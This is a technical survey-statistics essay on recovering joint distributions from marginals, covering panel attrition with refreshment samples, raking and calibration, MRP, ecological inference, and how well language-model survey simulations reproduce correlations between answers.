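Economists have used the condition to prove an identification result for panels, which are surveys that interview the same people more than once. Some people drop out before the second wave, perhaps because of something that happened since the first. Many panels therefore add a refreshment sample, a new random sample of the population drawn in the second wave.

This leaves the researcher with two marginals and a seed. The first wave gives the distribution of first answers, and the refreshment sample gives the distribution of second answers. The seed comes from the people who stayed, who are the only ones with linked answers and are a selected group. For a question with five options, there are 25 unknown staying rates, one for each pair of answers, but the two marginals give at most ten equations.

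Hirano, Imbens and colleagues (1998), in *Combining Panel Data Sets with Attrition and Refreshment Samples*, closed that gap with an assumption about dropout, in work that *Econometrica* published in 2001. If z₁ and z₂ are a person's answers in the two waves, they assumed that

chance of staying = G(k₁(z₁) + k₂(z₂))

where G is a known increasing function and k₁ and k₂ can be anything. Under this assumption, called additive nonignorability, the data identify the joint distribution. With five options there are now ten unknown values to find. If G is the exponential function, the chance of staying is a product of a factor for each wave. Franguridi and colleagues use this case to compute the answer by raking the stayers' table to the two marginals, and they show that the method also works for continuous variables such as income.

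The theorem allows dropout to depend on the second answer, even though the researcher never sees that answer for those who left. The more common assumption, missing at random, allows dropout to depend only on answers already given. Franguridi and Kapteyn (2026), in *Testing selection on observables in parametric models with refreshment samples*, point out that the estimate under missing at random is what raking gives after a single step, when it has matched the first wave but not yet the second. Further raking changes nothing if that table agrees with the refreshment sample. If they disagree by more than chance would explain, the researcher can reject missing at random. Their test measures the distance between the one-step table and the fully raked one.

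No such test exists for additive nonignorability itself. *Identification and estimation of panel data models with attrition using refreshment samples* (2011) extends the model to any number of waves and states that the model has no testable implications, because identifying the joint distribution uses all the available information. The exponential version permits one partial check, which is that the implied chances of staying must not exceed 100%. Franguridi and colleagues note that raking does not impose this restriction.

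That check can easily miss a failure. Suppose A and B are the same question in two waves. Yes falls from 60% to 50%, and 30% of people change their answer. Of those who keep their answer, 90% stay in the panel, but only 45% of those who change it do. Among those who stay in the panel, 17.6% changed their answer, and the odds ratio is 24 instead of the population's 6. Raking matches both waves exactly but puts the share who changed at 19.2%, far below the true 30%. The implied staying rates range from 62% to 98%, so nothing looks wrong.

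Raking can fail when dropout depends on the combination of the two answers. It still works if the chance of staying is an exponential function of the rise in someone's income, because that function splits into a factor for each year's income. The chance of staying does not split this way if it depends on a threshold, such as losing a fifth of one's income, or on the size of a change regardless of its direction. These are plausible reasons for leaving a panel. Franguridi and colleagues give the example of a household that moves away after its head loses a job. *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (2013) finds the same limit in a model for panels of two or more waves, where refreshment samples identify the separate effect of an unseen answer on dropout but not its interactions with other answers.

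Even without any assumption about dropout, the stayers' answers rule out some joint distributions. In this example, stayers make up 76.5% of the population, and their pairs of answers must be part of the true table. Together with the marginals, these pairs limit the share who changed to between 19% and 36%. The raked estimate is almost at the bottom of that range. The bounds widen as more people leave, and Franguridi and colleagues expect them to be uninformative in general.

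Refreshment samples also require that being interviewed once does not change people's later answers. Okubo (2026), in *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples*, studies the case where people answer a second interview differently than they would have as newcomers. If nobody drops out, comparing the panel with the refreshment sample reveals the effect. With unrestricted dropout, the data generally leave a range of possible effects, because a difference between stayers and newcomers could come from the earlier interview or from dropout.

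### Other distances, other assumptions about selection

KL divergence is one of several distances that statisticians minimise when they calibrate a sample. Deville and Särndal (1990), in *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling*, set up the general problem, and the journal version of 1992 made it standard. Each respondent j starts with a weight d_j, usually based on the chance of selection. Calibration replaces it with a new weight w_j. As *Incorporating auxiliary information to increase sampling precision* sets out, the solution is

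w_j = d_j × F(x_j λ)

where x_j contains the respondent's values on the calibration variables, λ is chosen so that the totals match, and F depends on the distance. For raking, F(u) is exp(u). For the linear method it is 1 + u, which is easier to compute but can make a weight negative.

*Understanding calibration estimators in survey sampling* notes that these estimators are all asymptotically equivalent to the regression method, which has encouraged the view that the choice of distance is a technical detail. That view is reasonable if the starting weights correctly reflect each person's chance of being observed, because a large sample with correct weights is already close to the truth and any sensible method makes only a small correction.

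Little and Wu (1991), in *Models for Contingency Tables with Known Margins*, compared raking with three other methods when the sampled population differs from the target population. They proved that each of the four is the maximum-likelihood method for a particular model of how the two populations differ. Yi and Bhattacharya (2016), in *Constrained Inference When the Sampled and Target Populations Differ*, write out the distances and models. In terms of response rates, each model requires a different quantity to be the sum of one term for A and one term for B. The last column of the table below gives each method's result for the seed from the first run, where the right answer is 40%. In the table, p is a cell's share in the sample and q is its adjusted share.

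| Method | Quantity minimised | What must be a sum of an A term and a B term | Yes-yes share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raking | Σ q log(q/p) | Logarithm of the response rate | 40.0% |
| Least squares | Σ (q − p)²/p | One divided by the response rate | 42.4% |
| Maximum likelihood under random sampling | −Σ p log q | The response rate | 38.0% |
| Minimum chi-squared | Σ (q − p)²/q | Square of the response rate | 36.7% |

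Raking is exact in this example because the response rates are products, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. If each answer had instead added or subtracted a fixed number of percentage points, maximum likelihood under random sampling would have been exact and raking slightly off. These errors would remain even in an infinite sample. All four tables match the marginals, so we cannot tell from the marginals which model of selection is correct.

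Little and Wu compared the methods on a health survey and in simulations with several kinds of selection. Least squares did worst, and both raking and maximum likelihood beat minimum chi-squared. Earlier studies, which assumed random sampling, had put minimum chi-squared slightly ahead. Yi and Bhattacharya found in later simulations that raking's advantage need not hold when the known facts are inequalities, for example that one cell is no larger than two others. On this evidence, raking is a sensible default, although the simulations covered only the kinds of selection their designers thought of.

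None of the four models allows an arbitrary interaction between the answers. Starting from the seed with an odds ratio of 81, the methods all put the yes-yes share between 46.7% and 50%, well above 40%. For that sample, better information about the dependence between the answers would help far more than a different distance.

### Empty cells and conflicting totals

Raking only rescales the cells of the seed table, so a cell that is zero in the seed stays zero. Suppose that nobody in a sample says yes to B only, although 10% of the population would. Only one table has the right marginals and a zero in that cell, and in it all of the 50% who say yes to B also say yes to A. Raking converges to this table and gives no warning that it is wrong. The share saying yes to both is then at its upper Fréchet bound, and the KL divergence from the truth is infinite because the estimate assigns zero probability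 to a combination of answers that 10% of the population would give.

If the empty cell is yes to A only, there is no solution. Everyone who says yes to A would also have to say yes to B, but 60% say yes to A and only 50% say yes to B. Raking then eventually alternates between two tables, one that matches A with 60% in the yes-yes cell and one that matches B with 50% there. Shi and Estep state the general requirement that at least one distribution must satisfy all the constraints while giving no weight to any cell that is zero in the seed.

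Long questionnaires usually produce sparse tables. Ten yes-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so a sample of 1,000 people must miss some of them and will usually miss hundreds. Huang and colleagues face the same problem when they rake questionnaires generated by a language model, because reweighting cannot add a set of answers that the model never produced.

Some cells are empty because the combination is logically impossible, and raking should keep those at zero. But it is not always possible to tell from the sample alone whether a combination is impossible or just rare. Si and Zhou observe that treating every empty sample cell as empty in the population biases the results, especially for small subgroups. Adding a small number to each empty cell lets raking proceed, but the odds ratios involving those cells then depend on the number chosen.

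The totals can conflict, typically because they come from different sources. If one source reports that women are 51% of adults and another publishes an age-by-sex table in which they are 52%, no joint distribution satisfies both. Conflicts between two-way tables can be harder to spot. Suppose A, B and C are yes-or-no questions, and the answers to A and B always agree in one table, those to B and C always agree in a second, and those to A and C never agree in a third. Every question can have 50% yes answers in each table where it appears, yet no population could produce all three tables.

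Users can miss such conflicts unless they check whether raking has converged. Each step matches one marginal and disturbs the others, and Albertus and Berthet note that users stop after some number of rounds with the "implicit hope" that the earlier constraints still nearly hold. If the totals conflict, the result depends on which marginal was matched last.

Si and Zhou instead treat the known totals as noisy measurements. Their method, Bayes-raking, gives the population cells prior distributions and requires the totals to match only approximately. It also assigns plausible small sizes to cells that happened to be empty in the sample. In their simulations, it did as well as ordinary raking in large samples and better when the table was sparse or the raking variables were related to one another. The improvement comes from the prior distributions and from an explicit model of who enters the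 sample. That model gives each variable its own effect on the logit scale, so Bayes-raking, like ordinary raking, needs an assumption about how a person's characteristics combine to affect their chance of being observed.

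## What does multilevel regression and poststratification recover?

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) predicts how each kind of person would answer a survey, including kinds the survey missed, and averages those predictions by how many people of each kind the population contains. Raking, by contrast, reweights the people who answered. MRP needs the joint distribution of people's background traits as an input and returns the marginal of one outcome, for the whole population or for each area, so it doesn't recover a joint distribution from marginals. Researchers who have only the marginals of the traits must construct the joint distribution themselves, although for many estimates, lacking the true one matters less than one might expect.

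### The four steps

Researchers start by choosing traits that both the survey and the census record, such as age, education and region. Each combination of traits is a cell. They then:

1. fit a regression to the survey that predicts the outcome from the traits;
2. use the regression to predict the outcome in every cell, which gives a share p_j for cell j;
3. look up the number of people in each cell, N_j, in a population table, usually from a census;
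4. take the weighted average, Σ N_j p_j / Σ N_j.

For a single area, the sums in the last step cover only the cells in that area.

For a yes-no outcome, a typical regression has the form

log(p/(1 − p)) = α₀ + α_age + α_education + α_region

where each age group, education level and region has its own α. As Pitts, Yomogida and colleagues explain in *Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Using Margins of Poststratifiers*, the multilevel part is that the effects of, say, all the regions come from one normal distribution with mean zero, whose spread the model estimates from the data. This produces partial pooling, in which estimates for small groups borrow information from larger ones.

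In the simplest case, suppose that about 40% of people say yes and that the true share varies between cells with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The estimate for a cell with 6 respondents then gives about 20% of the weight to their answers and 80% to the overall average. In a cell with 600 respondents, their answers get 96% of the weight.

Surveys normally have small and empty cells. *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data* (Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman, 2021) divides a Pew poll of 2,062 people from the 2016 US election into cells by eight traits. The cells with at least one respondent cover less than a quarter of the population. MRP can still make predictions for the empty cells because the regression estimates each trait's effect from respondents in other cells. Like raking on background traits, MRP assumes that taking part in the survey is unrelated to the outcome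 within each cell.

### One outcome at a time

In the two-question example, running MRP separately for questions A and B can at best recover the two marginals, 60% and 50%. Those marginals are consistent with any overlap from 10% to 50%.

The cell predictions can narrow this range. Suppose the population consists of two age groups of equal size. In the younger group, 80% say yes to A and 70% to B, and in the older group, 40% and 30% do. Applying the Fréchet bounds within each group and averaging puts the share who say yes to both between 25% and 50%. Assuming the answers are independent within each age group gives 34%, which is closer to the true 40% than the 30% implied by full independence. Conditioning on more traits won't necessarily help. In Wu and Xiao's debt example, conditioning on investment ownership barely changed the estimate.

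A multivariate version of MRP would have to model the answers to A and B together, using a survey that records both for each respondent. For each cell, the model must predict the shares of people who answer yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no. That takes three numbers per cell. Separate models provide only two, and the third is in effect the odds ratio. Weighting the four shares by the population table then gives the joint distribution of A and B.

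With ten questions, each cell needs 1,023 numbers, so the model needs a simplifying assumption, perhaps that the odds ratio between two questions is the same in every cell. The assumption about response also becomes stronger, because taking part must be unrelated, within a cell, to the combination of answers as well as to each answer alone.

Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, lists Goplerud and Auslen's *Multivariate MRP* (2025) among recent extensions of the outcome model. In general, a model can link two outcomes across regions without linking each person's answers. It might, for example, allow regions with high support for one policy to have high support for another. This could improve both marginals, but it wouldn't show whether the same people support both policies, since two policies can be popular in the same regions and still have mostly different supporters.

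### When the traits' marginals are enough

The population table in step 3 is often missing. Marbach notes that statistical agencies suppress detailed tables for small areas to protect privacy, and that censuses rarely record party identification, one of the strongest predictors of political opinion. *Subnational Public Opinion Estimation Using MrsP* (Ornstein, 2017) gives the example of South Africa, which has excellent census data for roughly 2,000 electoral wards but publishes no ward-level table that crosses more than two variables.

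Let the two-question table now describe traits instead of answers: 60% of people own their home, 50% live in a city, and 40% do both. Suppose 20% of people with neither trait support some policy, owning a home adds 10 percentage points, and living in a city adds 20. If these effects simply add up, overall support is

0.20 + 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.36

This calculation uses only the marginals, so the answer is 36% whether 40% of people have both traits, or 30%, or any other share that the marginals allow. Ornstein proves that, for any number of traits, the product of the marginals gives the same estimate as the true population table if the outcome model is linear and additive.

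Now suppose that having both traits has an extra effect, d = 0.3, so that 80% of homeowners in cities support the policy. Overall support becomes

0.36 + 0.3 × (share of people with both traits)

Support is 48% with the true share of 0.40 and 45% with the independent table's share of 0.30. This 3-percentage-point error is d times the error in that cell's share. Ben-Michael and colleagues derive a similar formula for weighted survey estimates with any number of traits. The bias is a sum of terms, each the strength of an effect on the outcome times the error in the corresponding population shares. Matching the marginals removes the terms for single traits but leaves those for combinations of two or more.

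Ornstein's result shows that two estimates agree, but both can still be inaccurate. Two districts could have the same marginals even though 40% of people have both traits in one and 30% in the other. If the interaction d is 0.3, true support differs by 3 points between the districts, but an additive model gives both the same estimate, even with perfect population tables.

Most MRP models for yes-no outcomes are logistic. Their effects add on the log-odds scale, so the traits can interact on the probability scale even without an interaction term in the regression. Suppose people with neither trait have log-odds of −3 and each trait adds 2. Support is then 4.7% with neither trait, 26.9% with one and 73.1% with both. Adding the two separate effects would give 49.1%, so d is 0.24, and a 10-point error in the share with both traits changes estimated support by 2.4 points.

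The logistic curve is much straighter in the middle. If people with neither trait have log-odds of 0 and each trait adds 0.5, support is 50% among people with neither trait, 62% among those with one and 73% among those with both. Then d is about −0.01, and the same 10-point error changes estimated support by only 0.1 points.

Ornstein used linear models so that the theorem would apply, even for the yes-no question of whether South Africans intended to vote for the African National Congress. Marbach considers the theorem of limited use because applied work relies on non-additive models, such as logistic regressions with many interactions. This objection is right for the exact theorem, but an approximate version covers many more cases, since support for most contested policies is not close to 0% or 100%.

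### Ways to fill in the population table

When the marginals aren't enough, the missing dependence has to come from somewhere:

| Method | Population figures it needs | Where the rest of the table comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Product of marginals | Marginals of the traits | Assumed independence |
| Adjusted product | Marginals of the traits | Correlations in a survey |
| Raked survey table | Marginals of the traits | Odds ratios in a survey |
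| Embedded MRP | Joint distribution of all traits except the missing one | The missing trait's distribution within each survey cell |
| Bayes-raking | Marginals, possibly inexact | A survey, plus a model of who takes part |
| Multilevel calibration weighting | Counts for every combination it balances | Nothing is missing |

Leemann and Wasserfallen (2017), in *Extending the Use and Prediction Precision of Subnational Public Opinion Estimation*, introduced the product of marginals to MRP as "synthetic poststratification", and also introduced the adjusted product. They tested their estimates against real referendum votes in 26 Swiss cantons. They added party identification to the census table of age, gender and education, using each canton's party vote shares as the missing marginal. According to Marbach, in the four referendums they analysed most closely, adding party identification predicted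 the results with a lower mean squared error than MRP with the census table alone.

A second test used support for same-sex marriage in 174 US state senate districts, with age as the added trait. Leemann and Wasserfallen reported a mean squared error of 0.008. Marbach found an indexing error in their code that gave each age group the effect estimated for the next-younger group. The corrected figure is 0.013, the same as for MRP without age. Synthetic poststratification therefore helped in Switzerland, where the added trait was a strong predictor, but not in the US, where it was a weak one.

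The adjusted product rescales to each marginal only once, so it may not match all of them. Marbach prefers to keep raking until the table matches every marginal. This made little difference in the Swiss data, where the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99 and the raked version correlated slightly less with the actual votes (0.86 compared with 0.89). Both methods usually take the dependence between traits from a national survey because local samples are too small, so they assume that traits go together in the same way in every area.

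Pitts and colleagues compared raked tables with the true population table in a simulation. Their population had 25,606 people and four traits with four categories each. They drew 500 samples of about 800 people under each of three response patterns. For a yes-no outcome, using the raked table instead of the true one increased the typical error by at most 0.04 percentage points. For a continuous outcome with a mean of 5.10, the largest gap was between errors of 0.036 and 0.042. But this was an easy test because each of the 256 cells held roughly 100 people, so the traits were almost independent and even the product of marginals would have been nearly correct.

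Sometimes the population data don't include even the marginal of an important trait. In *Embedded multilevel regression and poststratification*, Li and Si (2022) estimate from the survey how common the missing trait is within each cell of the known traits, then use these estimates to extend the population table. They try three methods: a bootstrap that builds synthetic populations, random draws based on the observed frequencies, and a regression that predicts the missing trait. All three assume that the missing trait has the same relationship to the known traits in the sample as in the population.

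Li and Si tested embedded MRP on a simulated population of 10,000, drawing 200 samples that averaged about 4,100 people. Ordinary MRP, which left out the missing trait, estimated the overall share just as well as embedded MRP, with a typical error of 0.7 percentage points. For four subgroups defined partly by the missing trait, ordinary MRP had biases of 3.3 to 8.0 points, and its 95% intervals almost never contained the true value. The embedded versions had biases of at most 1.1 points, and their intervals contained the true value at least 87% of the time. For subgroups defined by the known traits alone, ordinary and embedded MRP gave similar results.

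If the missing trait's marginal is known, researchers can correct the predictions with a logit shift, a step mentioned in *Survey Statistics* (2026), on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. They add the same constant to the trait's log-odds in every cell, chosen so that the predicted total matches the known one. For a yes-no trait, this gives the same table as raking the predictions, because both methods leave the odds ratios unchanged.

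Bayes-raking estimates the population table and the outcome together. Si and Zhou tested it on 51,714 New York adults from the 2011 American Community Survey, treated as the whole population. Five traits divided these adults into 986 cells, and each sample of roughly 2,000 people had no one in about 400 of them. Bayes-raking and ordinary raking both estimated the overall share at 59%, with a typical error of 1 percentage point. But for four groups of poor people over 35, raking's 95% intervals contained the true value only 82% to 89% of the time, and Bayes-raking did better. In another simulation, where the raking variables overlapped, raking's errors for subgroups were about three times as large as Bayes-raking's.

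These comparisons don't show how much of the improvement came from a better population table. Bayes-raking uses predicted outcomes, smoothed across cells, while ordinary raking uses only the observed answers. Si and Zhou also gave their outcome model the same form as the process that generated the data.

Multilevel calibration weighting addresses a different problem, where the population table exists but the sample is too sparse to match all of it. Ben-Michael and colleagues choose weights that match every marginal exactly and combinations of traits as closely as possible, with a penalty for very uneven weights. Reducing the penalty moves the method from matching only the marginals towards matching every cell.

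In the 2016 poll, these weights matched the population on pairs of traits much better than raking did, but they reduced the effective sample size from 1,431 to 1,099. In simulations based on the same data, balancing pairs reduced bias enough to justify the added variance, but balancing triples and groups of four as well did not. The method can't replace a missing joint distribution because it needs population counts for every combination it balances.

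### The range of estimates the marginals allow

Marbach proposes not choosing a population table at all. *Bounding MrP* keeps the fitted outcome model and asks how low and how high the MRP estimate could be across all tables that agree with the published figures. If π_c is the unknown population share of cell c and y_c is the predicted outcome there, the two ends of the range are

lowest and highest values of Σ π_c y_c

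where every π_c is at least zero and the shares add up to each published total. Both the objective and the constraints are linear, so standard linear-programming software can find the exact answers. Every value between the two ends corresponds to some possible table, and no value outside them does.

In the homeowner example with d = 0.3, the share of people with both traits can be anywhere from 10% to 50%, so estimated support ranges from 39% to 51%. With d = 0, estimated support is 36% whatever that share is. Researchers can also add known facts about the population as constraints, such as that no child under ten has a doctorate. Any estimate based on raking to the same totals must fall inside the range, but the adjusted product can fall outside it, and did in some of the US districts.

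The range reflects only uncertainty about the population table. To include sampling error, Marbach repeats the calculation for 1,000 draws from the fitted model's posterior and reports the shortest interval that fully contains 95% of the resulting ranges. In the Swiss data, this interval was only slightly wider than the ordinary interval for the raked estimate.

Marbach applied the method to the same four Swiss referendums, which concerned naturalisation decisions, government communication during campaigns, a VAT increase and a ban on new minarets. The published figures included each canton's joint distribution of age, gender and education and its party vote shares, but not how party was related to the other traits. Even so, the range of estimates was 1.6 percentage points wide on average, which is small compared with the differences between cantons. In three of the four referendums, every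 estimate within the ranges had a lower mean squared error than MRP without party identification, so adding the marginal of a strong predictor was better than using only the joint distribution of weaker ones.

The outcome model behind those ranges had no interactions between party and the other traits. When Marbach allowed the effect of party to vary by gender, education and age, the average width rose to 4.6 points. The survey and the population figures were the same, so the narrower ranges depended partly on assuming no such interactions. A researcher who suspects that party matters more for older voters should include that interaction when calculating the ranges. Marbach says the width also depends on how people are spread across the known marginals and how strongly the traits are related to the outcome.

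A narrow range also doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. In the US data, choosing the value closest to the actual vote within each district's range would have given a mean squared error of 0.011, which corresponds to a typical error of about 10.5 percentage points. Choosing the farthest value would have given 0.016, or about 12.6 points. No population table consistent with the marginals could remove the 10.5-point error, so most of it must have come from the survey or the outcome model.

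### Areas and smaller groups

Some practitioners doubt that estimating the full joint distribution is worth the effort. In *The continuing challenge of poststratification when we don't have full joint data*, also on Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, Torleif Halkjelsvik of the Norwegian Institute of Public Health asks what to do when registers provide several separate tables but no complete one. The statistician Andrew Gelman recommends first estimating a full population table, using everything known about it, including which cells are empty. A commenter with experience of US and UK elections replies that modelling the full joint distribution takes a lot of computing and does little to improve the accuracy of area estimates. The commenter usually uses the product of marginals and warns that a table based on old surveys will reproduce outdated dependence between variables.

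This is one commenter's experience, and they knew of no systematic comparison of the methods. But it fits the evidence from Switzerland and from Li and Si's simulation, where the missing information made little difference to overall shares. It also fits the arithmetic, because an area estimate is an average over all the area's cells, and errors in the population table affect it only through interactions.

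The commenter adds that the joint distribution does matter for groups within areas, such as an age group in one district. In the additive version of the homeowner example, support is 30% among homeowners outside cities and 50% among those in cities. Two thirds of homeowners live in cities in the true table, so 43.3% of homeowners support the policy. The independent table puts only half of them in cities, which gives 40%, an estimate 3.3 points too low, even though overall support is exactly 36% with both tables. With the extra effect of 0.3, the error grows to 8.3 points for homeowners, compared with 3 points for the whole population.

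## Does matching the marginals of many subgroups recover how answers go together?

Pollsters usually break their results down by age, sex, region or party, so developers can fit a language model to the marginals of many subgroups as well as to the overall ones. Doing so recovers part of the dependence between answers. If young people are more likely than others to say yes to A and also more likely to say yes to B, the two answers tend to go together in the population, and the subgroup marginals capture that tendency. But we can't tell from these marginals whether the young people who say yes to A are the same ones who say yes to B.

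### Splitting the covariance

Code yes as 1 and no as 0. The covariance of two answers is then the share of people who say yes to both minus the product of the two marginal shares, and it is zero when the answers are independent. So in group g, where shares a_g and b_g say yes to A and to B,

yes to both in group g = a_g b_g + Cov_g

Averaging over the groups, weighted by size, gives the overall share who say yes to both. Subtracting the product of the overall shares, ab, gives

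Cov(A, B) = average of Cov_g + (average of a_g b_g − ab)

Since a and b are the averages of a_g and b_g, the part in brackets is the covariance of the group means. This identity is the law of total covariance. Subgroup marginals determine the bracketed part but not the average covariance within groups.

The two equal age groups from the discussion of MRP show how much that can matter:

| | Yes to A | Yes to B | Yes to both, if independent within groups | Yes to both, possible range |
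|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 80% | 70% | 56% | 50% to 70% |
| Older | 40% | 30% | 12% | 0% to 30% |
| Everyone | 60% | 50% | 34% | 25% to 50% |

The true joint share is 40%, and independence would give 30%, so the total covariance is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10. Each age group's shares lie 0.2 above or below the overall shares on both questions, so the covariance of the group means is 0.04. The other 0.06 lies within the groups. Assuming independence within groups therefore recovers less than half of the covariance and raises the overall odds ratio only from 1 to about 2, while the true value is 6. An odds ratio of about 4 within each age group would account for the difference.

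The possible range for the share of all people who say yes to both is too wide to determine whether the answers are positively or negatively related. If 25% of people said yes to both, the overall odds ratio would be about 0.4, so people who said yes to A would be less likely than others to say yes to B, even though both answers are more popular among the young.

### When finer groups are enough

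The same formula applies when the groups are divided further, and any covariance between the new subgroups moves into the part that the marginals determine. If the answers are independent within every group, the subgroup marginals recover the joint distribution exactly. With more than two questions, this independence must hold for whole sets of answers as well as for pairs. In the extreme case, each group contains one person and its marginals are that person's answers, so the marginals are linked data.

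Surveys run out of respondents long before that. Kumagae and Kaneko divided 2,594 US respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes, by combinations of traits such as sex, age, education and income. Every group defined by nine or more traits had fewer than 100 people. In groups defined by eight traits, answers drawn independently from the group's marginals still resembled those of real respondents less closely than another human sample would, so some dependence between answers remained.

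The reason is that traits of this kind explain little of the variation in most opinions. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), Robinson gives a version of the law for correlations, which rearranges to

r = √(R_A R_B) × r_groups + √((1 − R_A)(1 − R_B)) × r_within

Here r is the correlation between the answers across all individuals, r_groups is the correlation between the group means, and r_within is the average correlation inside groups. R_A and R_B are the shares of the variance in each answer that group membership explains. Since r_groups cannot exceed 1, group differences can contribute at most √(R_A R_B) to the correlation. In the age example, they contribute 0.16 of the total correlation of 0.41.

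For real opinions, the limit can be far lower. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that, in the General Social Survey of US adults, political views explained about 10% of the variation in gender-role attitudes and about 1.5% in confidence in banks. Grouping people by political views could therefore contribute at most about 0.04 to the correlation between those two attitudes. If the actual correlation were 0.3, nearly all of it would come from variation within the political groups.

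Language models can instead exaggerate the differences between political groups. When Chen and colleagues asked four models to answer as people with given traits, political views explained 60% to 69% of the variation in simulated gender-role attitudes and up to 67% for confidence in banks. Political differences that large could alone produce a correlation above 0.6 between answers. Matching subgroup marginals would correct this exaggeration, which is a good reason to do it even though it doesn't determine how answers go together within each group.

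There may be a better grouping that no census measures. General distrust of institutions, for example, might explain most of the link between confidence in banks and confidence in the courts. But researchers usually have to infer such a trait from several answers by the same person, so they already need linked data to find it.

### What ecological inference adds

Social scientists have long tried to learn about individuals from the marginals of many areas, a problem known as ecological inference. Robinson used the 1930 US census to show that correlations across areas can be very different from correlations across individuals. Across nine regions, the percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents had a correlation of 0.946, but the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was only 0.203 across individuals. For foreign birth and illiteracy, the correlation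 was −0.619 across regions but +0.118 across individuals. Immigrants were more often illiterate than people born in the US (9.9% compared with 3.1%), but regions with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy.

Later methods add an assumption about what happens inside each area. We can try several of them on the age example by treating the two age groups as areas:

- **Method of bounds.** In 1953, Duncan and Davis proposed the calculation behind the range of 25% to 50% above, which assumes nothing about dependence.
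- **Neighbourhood model.** This assumes that the two answers are independent within each area, which gives the 34% above.
- **Goodman's regression.** This plots each area's share for B against its share for A, fits a straight line, and extends it to imaginary areas where everyone or nobody says yes to A. Here the line implies that 90% of people who say yes to A also say yes to B, which puts the share saying yes to both at 54%.

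The last result is impossible, because only 50% of people say yes to B. The same line implies that −10% of people who say no to A say yes to B. Goodman's regression assumes that people who give the same answer to A are, on average, equally likely to say yes to B whatever the mix of answers in their area. If the odds ratio is 4 in both age groups, this assumption is badly wrong, because among people who say yes to A, about 76% of the younger group and 47% of the older group say yes to B.

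Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, discuss the 1968 US presidential election, in which the segregationist George Wallace did better in North Carolina counties with larger Black populations. A line fitted to the county results would suggest that Black voters favoured him. Yet in a survey covering the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black respondents who reported voting said they had voted for him. In North Carolina, white support for Wallace was higher in counties where more Black people lived.

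Gary King's 1997 model combines Goodman's approach with the bounds. It assumes that the unknown rates in each area come from a normal distribution cut off at 0% and 100%. According to *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025), this stronger assumption produces estimates for individual areas that respect the bounds. The model would therefore avoid a result like 54%. But Kuriwaki and McCartan show that it relies on the same assumption as Goodman's to identify the average rates, so its estimates can stay within the bounds and still be wrong.

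Adding information about the areas can make the assumption more believable, since it then has to hold only among similar areas. But similar areas may differ too little to support an estimate. In the Wallace example, one could compare counties where a similar share of the population was enslaved in 1860. That share very closely predicts the current share of Black residents, so the current share would vary little among the counties being compared.

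Elections provide a direct test of whether these methods recover how two choices go together. Precinct results give the marginals for president and for the House of Representatives, and voters who split their ticket fall in the cells of the joint table where the two choices differ by party. Kuriwaki and McCartan tested methods on datasets in which they also knew the true combinations. The methods tended to underestimate ticket splitting, partly because ticket splitters are rarest in the areas with the most influence on the fitted line. In a second application, voting by race, the methods tended to overestimate how differently racial groups voted.

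*Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* allows a group's behaviour to change linearly with the make-up of the area. This assumption is weaker and more plausible than assuming no change, but it gives a range instead of a single estimate.

Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Ecological Inference*, make an assumption only about signs. For the age example, it would be that two associations point the same way:

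1. Within an age group, people who say yes to A are more likely to say yes to B.
2. Among people who give the same answer to A, those in the group where A is more popular are more likely to say yes to B.

The assumption also allows both associations to be negative instead, but the observed shares rule that out here, so the share saying yes to both must be between 34% and 50%. This range is about a third narrower than the one from the marginals alone, and it determines the direction of the dependence.

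Elzayn and colleagues applied the method to Covid-19 vaccination in US counties and estimated that 61% to 81% of Democrats and 33% to 56% of Republicans were vaccinated. The assumption narrowed the range for the difference between the parties by about 67% and ruled out a difference of zero. They checked the signs using health records for about a million people, linked to voter registration. The sample was not representative, but they needed it only to establish direction, which is much easier than estimating the whole joint distribution.

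### Better marginals, worse correlations

Williams and colleagues tested whether language models that fit subgroup marginals better also reproduce correlations better. They used 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten overlapping subgroups: men, women, two age groups, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, Middle Easterners, liberals and conservatives.

They compared two ways of steering Phi-3 Mini, a small language model. Persona prompting instructs the model to answer as, for example, a person born and raised in Germany. OpinionGPT is a version of the same model with separate fine-tuning for each subgroup, based on Reddit forums such as AskAGerman. For every subgroup and question, Williams and colleagues sampled 500 answers, asking each question on its own. They then compared the correlations in three steps:

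1. Calculate each subgroup's mean answer to each question.
2. For every pair of questions, calculate the correlation between their means across the ten subgroups.
3. Calculate the correlation between the model's list of results and the human list. A score of 1 means the two patterns agree perfectly.

They excluded 18 questions whose answers have no order and therefore no mean, leaving 175 questions, or 15,225 pairs. They also repeated the comparison after grouping the questions into 12 broad topics.

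| | Average distance from human marginals | Correlation score, questions | Correlation score, topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned (OpinionGPT) | 0.198 | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Persona prompting | 0.219 | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Human subgroup means, shuffled | | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| One half of the human data against the other | | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The fine-tuned model matched the marginals better than persona prompting did, but its correlation scores were worse. Neither method came close to the agreement between two halves of the human data, so sampling noise in the survey cannot explain the gap.

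The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the overall failure. Persona prompting did better on both measures only for the broad topics. For individual questions, the fine-tuned model had a smaller typical error in the correlations (0.638 compared with 0.679).

Phi-3 Mini was also unreliable. Reversing the order of the answer options shifted its average answers by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, although Williams and colleagues reduced this effect by using each order half the time. Larger and newer models seem to do better. Kumagae and Kaneko calculated the same score for four open-weight models on the survey's US respondents and got about 0.55 to 0.69. They used hundreds of narrower groups, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but their results are still well short of the human data. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*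 (2026) notes that giving simulated respondents written life stories also leaves errors in the correlations between answers.

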